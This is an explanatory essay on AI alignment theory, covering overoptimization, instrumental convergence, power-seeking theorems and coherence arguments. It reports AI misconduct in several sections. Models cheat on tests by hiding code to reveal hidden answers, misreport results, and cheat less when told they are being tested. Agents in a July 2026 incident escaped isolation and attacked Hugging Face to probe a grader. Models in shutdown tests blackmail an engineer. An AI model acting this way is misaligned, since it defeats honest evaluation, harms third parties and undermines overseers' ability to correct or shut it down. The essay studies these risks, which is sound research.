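Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good beforehand. In the real environment, 900 of them achieve little, with a score of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Another 99 are helpful, with a score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.9. One exploits a loophole, with a score of 1 and a true value of −1.

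| Optimization pressure λ | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

Weak optimization tends to select helpful policies because they are common and score fairly well, but strong optimization selects the policy that exploits the loophole, even if only one policy in a thousand does so.

Developers already apply limits like this. When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalize it for moving too far from the pretrained model, or they stop the training early. It is hard to know where to stop, because Goldilocks' law guarantees that a good value of λ exists but gives no method for finding it. Someone who watched only the average score in the table would see it rise steadily until the outcome was disastrous.

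Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. In practice, developers may get some warning, because they also test for things the objective doesn't score, and such a test could show the true value falling before it gets very low. But the test would have to measure what is being lost, and the loss would have to show up during testing. A limit also has a drawback, since a machine held close to familiar behavior is less likely to discover how to do something people can't yet do, such as cure cancer.

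### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking is the most direct evidence that trained systems exploit gaps in their objectives. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

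Cheating was so common that METR couldn't get a reliable measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a task length of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to 11,400.

Reinforcement learning may encourage this behavior. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting a flaw. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls this comparison suggestive but stresses that it covers one family of models and one set of tasks.

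The same benchmark doesn't show that more capable models generally cheat more. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of the tasks and exploited none of the flaws, while GPT-4o succeeded at 79.5% and exploited flaws 0.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale, and it warns against combining rates from different tests.

Newer models also differ widely in how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports this rate averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figure for Gemini 4 Neon with figures from the same test reported in TechRadar and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

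| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models available are near the top of this list, but that doesn't refute the claim that capability makes the problem worse. The claim is about making a machine more capable while keeping its objective the same. Developers change the objective and the training with every model, and they have been trying hard to stop reward hacking. The table shows that they can reduce it, but not what would happen if they didn't try.

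Even the low rates aren't negligible because, as Gray Swan points out, agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with 50 opportunities a day would cheat about twice a day at a rate of 4.1%, and about once every two and a half days at 0.8%.

Low cheating rates may also partly reflect models' awareness of being tested. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When one added sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single environment, chosen because Fable 5.2 was known to cheat there. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of peralice's other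 tests, but in some runs it misreported which numbers its solution used.

### The July 2026 incident

The most serious known case began with a test of cybersecurity skills at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

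Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unnoticed mistakes in the test, so they could pass only by fooling the grading program. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main motive for the attack seems to have been to find out how that program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, even though they tried to deceive the grader.

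The agents' reasoning shows that they often recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Understanding what people want doesn't by itself make a system pursue it. This matters for a common objection to the argument, that a machine clever enough to exploit a loophole would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted it to.

In other respects the agents were unlike the maximizer in the argument. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it already expected to fail, as some of these agents did. The agents also misjudged the grader. Early on, they had found a simple way to cheat, but they thought a further check would catch them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so much of the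 agents' later effort was unnecessary.

The evidence about motives also has a weakness, because the three people reviewing the material had far too much to read and relied heavily on AI tools. One of those tools, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

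### Are most cases harmless and easy to fix?

Marklund and colleagues accept that most of the reward hacking in earlier research did no serious harm, and that designers can usually fix a flaw in an objective once they find it. For example, if a coding agent tampers with a test, a developer loses an afternoon and then protects the test. On this view, reward hacking is an ordinary engineering problem that developers solve case by case. Gray Swan's lowest rates support this view.

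Marklund and colleagues reply that there are too many possible failures to find and exclude in advance. This argument is convincing only if some of the failures are too serious to fix afterward. Fixing flaws one at a time works when people notice each failure, the damage is limited, and the fix doesn't just teach the system to exploit something else. In the power grid example, the damage would not be limited, because people would learn about the loosened safety limits from the blackout.

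The July incident falls somewhere in between. OpenAI could repair the broken tasks, and according to Mother Jones it slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring. But it did so only after its agents had attacked another company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that this incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the incidents of six months earlier.

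It is less clear whether people will keep noticing failures. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have detected something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

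## Why agents with different goals would share some subgoals

People can correct a bad objective only while they can still switch the machine off or change its goal. A rational agent wouldn't necessarily resist either one, because the four axioms place almost no limits on what it prefers. It could prefer staying on, prefer being off, or be indifferent. But according to a well-known argument, most capable agents would resist, because being switched off or given a new goal would usually make them worse at achieving their current one.

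### Any intelligence, almost any goal

The argument usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom, who named the thesis, pictures intelligence and goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have enormous skill of this kind and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

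AIXI is a convenient example because the goal appears in only one place in its formula. Any other score based on AIXI's observations could replace the total reward without changing how the agent predicts its environment. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong cites AIXI to argue that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, and he makes the same claim about physically possible machines.

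The idea resembles the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine can't acquire better goals just by learning more facts. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate, because a machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might never acquire them.

Some philosophers object that reason judges ends as well as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes theories that base what people ought to do on their desires from theories that base it on what is valuable. Only the desire-based theories imply that a madman ought to intend the means to his mad ends. Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday,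 a preference Parfit considers irrational.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be superb at planning. Similarly, there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could lack that understanding and still be brilliant at engineering.

This reply succeeds because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly, and it leaves him with a claim about what is possible. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that a machine's goals will be random or bad. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers it a fair concern that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. How likely a bad goal is depends on how training works, which the thesis doesn't cover.

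### Means that suit most ends

The other half of the argument concerns what different goals have in common. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word, since most people file tax returns to avoid trouble and nobody has a drive to do it. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

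- **Survival.** An agent that still exists later can do more for its goal.
- **An unchanged goal.** An agent with a different goal later will probably stop working toward the present one.
- **Better thinking.** An agent that reasons well and knows more makes better decisions.
- **Better technology.** An agent with better tools gets more of what it values from the same materials.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

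The two vacuum cleaners from the earlier ten-step example show when this reasoning applies. Suppose someone may switch either machine off after step 3, when both squares are clean. The honest machine has nothing left to do because no new dirt arrives, so it scores 18 clean squares whether it is on or off. The dumping machine would miss three of the five units of dirt it could otherwise collect. If it can disable its switch in one step, it should, because it has a step to spare and can still collect all five. If dirt could reappear, the honest machine would also have a reason to stay on. Neither machine would act on the switch if its model of the world left the switch out.

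Each item on Bostrom's list has exceptions, many of which he gives himself. Survival matters less to software that can copy itself. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that such systems would spread their copies out so that losing one would matter less. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. An agent might also change its goals deliberately. For example, it might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal.

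Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to recheck the count, because each check always has some value, though less than the one before.

This holds only if checking uses up nothing the agent values. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and each check divides it by ten. The eighth check then raises the chance of success by less than one in a billion. If each check uses resources worth even a billionth of what the paperclips are worth to the agent, it should stop after seven. Bostrom accepts that the resources used matter, and adds that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it can't gather resources easily or has equally powerful rivals. He predicts unlimited expansion only for a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious opposition.

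### A theorem about staying on

Whether most goals favor staying switched on is partly a matter of counting, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about it.

Suppose a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. It stays in its end state forever and maximizes its average reward per step, so only the end state matters. If each of the four end states is given a random value from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best three times in four.

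The same proportion appears without any randomness. If designers assign a value of 10 to being off and 0 to the other three end states, the machine prefers to be off. But they could have assigned the 10 to any of the four, and in three of those cases the machine prefers to stay on.

The proof works by swapping values. If being off is best in some arrangement of values, exchanging its value with that of A makes staying on best. Each arrangement in which being off is best therefore yields one in which staying on is best, and no two yield the same one. So in at least half of all arrangements, staying on is at least as good as being off. In the small case, one can also swap with B or C, which raises the proportion to three in four.

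Turner and colleagues extend this argument to much larger environments, including ones with random events. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available through one choice include a matching copy of those available through another, the general theorem guarantees only that the choice with more outcomes is at least as good under at least half of all arrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. An agent that maximizes its average reward therefore tends to avoid the ghost, even though most of the reward functions counted are unrelated to the game's real score.

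The title's word "power" has a precise meaning. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best reward an agent could get from there on:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest discounted total reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the part the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A state that gives the agent a choice of three lasting end states has a power of about 3/4 when γ is close to 1, because the highest of three such random numbers is 3/4 on average.

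The action that gives an agent more power is not always the best one, so the theorem isn't true merely by definition. In one example from the paper, an action that keeps three end states open is best only a third of the time, because another action leads more directly to two of those states.

### What the counting assumes

The figure of three in four depends on how the problem is set up. The table shows the results for the small case under other assumptions. Each value is a random number between 0 and 1 unless otherwise noted in the row.

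| Assumption | How often staying on is best |
|---|---|
| One off state, and a free choice of three others | 75% |
| Two off states to choose from instead of one | 60% |
| A thousand other end states instead of three | 99.9% |
| Chance, not the machine, picks among the three | 50% |
| The machine cares only about the next step, before it reaches A, B or C | 50% |
| Being off is worth 0, and the others are equally likely to be positive or negative | 87.5% |
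| Being off is worth 0, and the others are always negative | 0% |

The modeler partly decides how many off states there are. If the machine's objective depends on whether it finished its work before someone switched it off, then "off and finished" and "off and unfinished" are different states. The last row describes a machine whose only objective is to save energy, so being off serves its objective.

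A more serious difficulty is that nobody chooses objectives by shuffling values at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't show this, though it may be true. A result about designers who exercise no judgment shows at most that designers should exercise judgment, while people want to know what will happen given the choices that designers make.

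The theorem also covers only optimal policies, in environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks involve hidden information. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. They also suggest that such machines would gather resources at other agents' expense, but this is a conjecture.

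A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that the decision-maker be optimal. It requires only that changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker's choice. In its simplest example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This decision-maker has no goal, yet it picks B for five of the six settings. If B stands for the larger set of outcomes, most settings lead to an outcome in that set.

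This is a broader result, but it still counts settings rather than estimating which ones developers will use. It also has an instructive exception. A decision-maker that picks A whatever the setting isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. A machine that always allowed people to switch it off, whatever other task they gave it, would be stubborn in exactly this way. The open question is whether training can produce such a machine. (The off-switch game, which Russell and others have studied, explores a different approach, in which the machine allows shutdown because it is unsure what people want.)

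Turner has since become more critical of the original theorem than many of its opponents. He now thinks that it treats reward as the trained system's goal, the mistake he described in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and that reasoning about optimal policies is misleading in AI safety. If training never made the tidying robot pursue reward, counting the reward functions that favor staying on reveals little about it. The theorem is more relevant to a system that plans toward a learned goal, but applying it would require counting the goals that training is likely to produce, which nobody knows how to do. Whether capable systems will maximize anything is a separate question.

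### Gallow's random desires

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent would have random desires, and asks which choices it would probably make. He concludes that random desires would make a few kinds of choice more likely, but mostly not the ones on Bostrom's list.

If Sia faces a single decision between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one, however different their consequences. This is consistent with the three-in-four result in the small case, which depends on the machine being able to choose again later if it stays on. When chance picks among A, B and C instead, staying on is worth the average of three random values rather than the highest, and its odds of being the better choice fall to even, as the table shows. So Gallow, like Turner and colleagues, finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later.

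But keeping its options open can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. Many possible plans start with playing and only one starts with the safe option, so random desires will usually lead her to pull the trigger.

He also finds a bias toward actions that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose a certain outcome or either of two coin flips, each between two other outcomes. If the values of the outcomes follow a bell curve, the certain outcome is the best option about 37% of the time, rather than a third. Each coin flip is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages tend to be less extreme, so the certain outcome is more often the best of the three options and also more often the worst. This bias may even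 count against self-improvement, since Sia can't easily predict what she would do with a better mind.

Gallow's third bias, towards keeping one's current desires, does match an item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make her take the first prize. She may also care about the change itself, so there are three possible outcomes: keeping her desires and getting the first prize, keeping them and getting the second, and changing them and getting the first. If the values she assigns to these outcomes are random, each is equally likely to be best. Two of the three require her to keep her desires, so she keeps them two times in three.

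Others reject even this item. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Someone who gives up on climbing a mountain isn't irrational for skipping the training. This is a good objection to the claim that rationality forbids changing goals. It is less convincing for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because such an agent evaluates the change beforehand, and the change usually looks bad by the goal it still has.

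The assumption of random desires makes Gallow's results hard to apply in either direction, because real objectives aren't random. A company that rewards a machine for revenue, solved problems or packages delivered gives it a goal with no upper limit, so the machine usually benefits from more time and resources. Random desires include vast numbers of goals that no company would choose, such as wanting one exact sequence of events. Gallow concludes that one can't identify the dangers of AI by reasoning alone, and that researchers should study what kinds of desires AI systems are likely to have.

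### From useful to catastrophic

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars helpful but has no plans to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology, since doing so would delay the milk.

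Suppose that, in the small case, resisting shutdown lowers the machine's payoff by 0.5, on the scale where end states are worth between 0 and 1. Staying on is then worthwhile only about 27% of the time, instead of 75%. With a hundred end states to choose from instead of three, the figure is still only 49%.

A common reply is that the downsides of resistance would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the machine's desires. He is right about downsides such as having to deceive someone, which bother only an agent that minds deceiving people. But a more capable machine is less likely to fail and needs less time for an attempt, and both the risk of failure and the time taken matter for most goals. We should therefore expect resistance to become more worthwhile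 as machines improve, though not for every goal.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related problem that the argument needs a definition of "promoting" a goal. If it means raising the probability of success, the definition must also specify the alternative used for comparison. Buying a faster computer improves a machine's chance of calculating a trillion digits of π compared with doing nothing, but perhaps not compared with starting the calculation now.

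Thorstad adds that even an agent that pursues power may want only a little of it. He would like to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A prediction of catastrophe needs evidence that machines would seek so much power that people permanently lost control. He thinks the existing theorems fall far short of showing this, and he notes that they model a machine clever enough to defeat humanity as having the simple motives of a basic reinforcement learner.

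Thorstad's point about degree is correct, and no theorem discussed here answers it. His suggestion that machines may have moral understanding is less reassuring, because he himself separates understanding from motivation, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Boredom, old age and a wish for others' approval also limit people's ambition, and a machine might lack these limits. Russell argues that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely, and that the machine needs no goals of its own. His argument gives much more reason to worry about a machine that maximizes a fixed objective than about one with many competing motives.

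### Models that avoid shutdown

Researchers have begun to test language models directly. In one kind of test, they place a model in a fictional situation where it learns that someone may switch it off, and they give it a way to interfere. According to Hindustan Times, Russell described cases where a model went through the email of the engineer responsible for switching it off, found evidence of wrongdoing, and blackmailed him. Russell said such tests show that AI systems have a "very strong self-preservation instinct".

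In one such test by Kutasov and colleagues, the blackmail rate was 65% before extra training, but people disagree about why models do this. It could be instrumental reasoning of the kind Bostrom describes, in which the model infers that it can't finish its task if it is shut down and acts to prevent that. If so, the behavior should depend on whether the shutdown threatens the task. A model that predicts a replacement will finish the work equally well would have no such reason to resist.

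Russell's explanation is that models trained on human writing imitate people, who want to stay alive. Kutasov and colleagues' findings fit a version of this, since Claude's behavior depended partly on whether the AI in the scenario shared its name. The name should make no difference if Claude is only calculating how to reach a goal. But the two explanations are compatible, because people and fictional characters also reason about how to reach their goals, and a model that imitates them well will imitate that reasoning.

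A less alarming possibility is that the instructions are unclear. If a researcher tells a model to finish a task and then announces a shutdown that would interrupt it, the instructions don't specify which takes priority, and a model that keeps working may have misinterpreted them. Researchers can test this by stating that the shutdown takes priority and seeing whether the resistance stops. Unclear instructions could explain why a model ignores or delays a shutdown, but they are a poor explanation of blackmail, which few people would consider a reasonable reading of an order to finish a task.

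The explanations lead to different expectations about future models. If the behavior is mostly imitation, developers can reduce it by giving models better examples to imitate, as Kutasov and colleagues did. If it is mostly instrumental reasoning, it could return whenever a model has a goal that a shutdown would interfere with and is capable enough to prevent the shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues' success doesn't show which explanation is right, because their training may have changed the model's goals as well as the characters it imitates. It also doesn't contradict Omohundro's prediction, which applied only to systems in which nobody had counteracted the tendency.

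## Whether capable AI systems must maximize expected utility

The case for shared subgoals is strongest for agents that maximize something, but an agent can have preferences without maximizing anything. It might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or it might leave some options unranked. The coherence argument holds that advanced AI systems would maximize expected utility anyway, because a system that didn't would keep losing things it valued. Omohundro suggested the idea, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it.

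Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument into three premises:

- An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that is certain to cost it something it values.
- Advanced AI systems won't be exploitable in this way.
- Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

If the first two premises are true, advanced systems will satisfy the axioms, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they will act as if they maximize expected utility. If the third is also true, this conclusion is worth knowing. Bales thinks all three premises are false as stated, but that a weaker version of each is worth defending. He adds that Yudkowsky's own views are more careful than this summary of them.

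### Paying to get back to the start

Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the slightly higher salary doesn't make up for the lower prestige. For the same reason, she prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because an extra $1,000 is worth the loss of prestige to her.

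The dean charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to swap back to the full one. She now has her original offer and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

This version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can see that the second swap would lead to the third, and so back to the full professorship. She would rather stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a job she prefers. Gustafsson therefore describes a better scheme, which the dean can announce in advance:

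1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and he will make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship for free.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the assistant professorship for free.

She could keep the full professorship without paying anything by refusing every offer. But she knows that at the last step she would take the assistant professorship, because she prefers it to the full one. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore leave her with the assistant one, which she likes less, so she would accept the associate professorship. So if she doesn't pay now, she will end up an associate professor. As long as she would give up $20 to avoid that, she will pay to keep the full professorship she already has.

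She pays because she plans ahead. If small sums never change her preferences, she loses more than a million dollars in a longer version of the scheme. This is a good argument that cyclic preferences are a liability, at least for an agent that meets someone like the dean.

### A pump for options that are hard to compare

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. For example, the person who can't rank a military career against the priesthood prefers the military career at higher pay (A) to the same career at lower pay (A−), but has no preference between either of these and the priesthood (B).

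Suppose she has A, and someone offers her B in exchange. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A− for B, and again she may accept. She ends up in the military at the lower salary, when she could have kept the higher one by doing nothing.

But her preferences don't require her to accept either trade. If she refuses the second, the exploiter has swapped one career for another and made no profit.

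Thornley (2023) builds on this weakness in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem describe what follows *if* an agent satisfies certain axioms, and neither is about losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern losses, since they show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But they constrain only beliefs, not preferences.

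The complete class theorem comes closest to proving the coherence argument's conclusion. Roughly, it states that a policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it assumes much of what the coherence argument needs to prove.

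The remaining arguments, money pumps, rest on assumptions about how agents choose, so they aren't theorems. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the money pump for incomplete preferences, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After the woman in the example gives up A for B, she refuses A− because it is worse than A. She ends up with either A or B and regrets neither.

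The rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming and she plans ahead. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make her act against a preference only if B were worse than A, so that she had to take C, and she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that turning down A could only get her something worse, so she would have kept it.

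### Replies to Thornley

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on Thornley's essay that its title is wrong, because the theorems are real and plainly concern a kind of coherence. This dispute is mostly about a word, since Thornley is happy for people to call them coherence theorems as long as nobody uses them to show that incoherent agents lose out. Their more substantial disagreement is about completeness, which Habryka found a reasonable assumption but didn't defend in detail.

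Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem by arguing that whenever an agent has no preference between two things, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no grounds to object. If this established completeness, the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the argument for expected utility maximization. But this is the same pump as in the careers example, and an agent with no preference between B and A− can still refuse the swap because of what it turned down earlier.

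He also asked for an example of an incoherent agent that never wasted anything and was powerful, since even a rock wastes nothing. Thornley answered that one can imagine an arbitrarily powerful agent with the preferences in the careers example. That shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training a system to be capable would produce one.

Gustafsson had already considered escapes of this kind and rejected them. In his view, only the options still available should affect a choice. Once A is gone, having turned it down is a sunk cost, and it shouldn't stop her from taking A−. If he is right, an exploiter can do much better than the simple pump. The woman again starts with A, and the exploiter announces four offers, any of which ends the game if she accepts it:

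1. Keep A and pay $20.
2. Keep A and pay $40.
3. Take B for free.
4. Take B and pay $20.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps A for free. But these sums are too small to settle the choice between the careers, so at the last offer she might go either way. If she refuses the third offer, she therefore risks paying for B when she could have had it for nothing, with no chance of anything she prefers to B. If she is cautious, she accepts the third offer. The second offer then becomes a choice between A at a cost of $40 and B, and again she might go either way. Refusing the first offer would therefore risk paying $40 for A instead of $20, with no chance of anything she prefers to A at $20. So she accepts the first offer and pays $20 to keep A.

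With Thornley's rule, she pays nothing. After refusing to keep A for $20, she won't pay $40 for it, and after refusing B for free, she won't pay $20 for it. The pump works only if she ignores her past refusals. Gustafsson may be right that a perfectly rational agent would ignore them, but the coherence argument is a prediction about AI systems. A system that remembers what it has turned down never loses anything, so it is under no pressure to start ignoring its past refusals.

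### Two people and a pizza

An agent might still have some other reason to fill in its missing preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* compares an agent with incomplete preferences to two people, David and John, who have to share a pizza and can each veto a swap of toppings. They value three of the toppings as follows.

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
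| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either of the other toppings.

Suppose half the time an agent has a mushroom pizza and someone offers it anchovy, and the other half it has anchovy and someone offers it pepperoni. The agent has four possible plans.

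| Plan | Average value to David | Average value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only the swap to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only the swap to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both do better without their vetoes, so they have a reason to sign a contract giving them up. Under the contract, the pair prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, with no option left unranked.

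The contract doesn't always benefit both David and John. If three-quarters of the offers were to swap anchovy for pepperoni, David would lose by giving up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having him give it up with a probability of only one in three, so that both gain again. They conclude that an agent with this kind of gap in its preferences has an incentive to complete them. They present the argument as a sketch, not a full proof, and note that it assumes, for example, that David and John agree about which offers are likely.

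Thornley replied that the loss comes from the vetoes, not from the missing preferences. An agent can instead reject any plan if another available plan is at least as good for both David and John and better for one of them. In the example, this rule excludes only the plan to veto both swaps, so the agent can follow any of the other three without first completing its preferences.

Wentworth replied that agents often don't know what offers are coming. But an agent can weigh plans by the probabilities of different offers, as in the example. Sami Petersen has also proved that, in general, an agent with incomplete preferences can choose so that no other course of action would predictably have been better by its own standards. His proof makes no assumptions about how large or complicated the sequence of decisions is.

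Thornley's critics have a stronger objection about the long run. Each time the agent applies his rule, its past choices limit its future ones a little more, so it behaves more and more as if it had complete preferences. He answers that this process could take a very long time or never finish. But he concedes that an agent would have no obvious reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. If it came to prefer B to A, it would choose B, and it has no objection to B now. This matters to him because he hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that let people switch them off.

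Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to predict what a system will do rather than discover how it decides. He doesn't develop the point, but the pizza example suggests how it might work. Each of the three remaining plans is best under some weighting of David's and John's interests, so someone who saw only this decision could describe the agent as maximizing an ordinary utility function. That description would no longer fit if the agent favored David in this decision and John in the next.

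### A penny to avoid any risk

Bales instead rejects the claim about exploitation because of the continuity axiom. The agent that refuses to accept any chance of killing an innocent person violates this axiom. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of a death, and the same penny to remove a 1% chance, a 0.1% chance, and so on without limit, even as the benefit shrinks toward nothing.

Each payment buys a real reduction in risk, so this isn't a certain loss, though it may seem foolish. A swindler couldn't easily profit from it either. If he demanded £100 to prevent some infinitely bad event, the agent would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could prevent more harm elsewhere.

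One could make the coherence argument without the continuity axiom, since mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy only the other three axioms, and even of agents that also lack completeness. But dropping each axiom makes the conclusion less informative, because the remaining axioms rule out fewer kinds of behavior.

### Whether AI systems would avoid exploitation

Even where an axiom protects an agent from money pumps, a capable system might not satisfy it. One might expect it to, because developers work hard to make their systems competent, the market rewards the ones that succeed, and AI systems increasingly help to improve their successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove them.

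Bales points out that similar pressures haven't removed violations of the expected utility axioms elsewhere. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. A democracy can prefer X to Y under one government, Y to Z under the next, and Z to X under the one after that. Some evidence suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people's preferences respond to more details and so have more ways to conflict.

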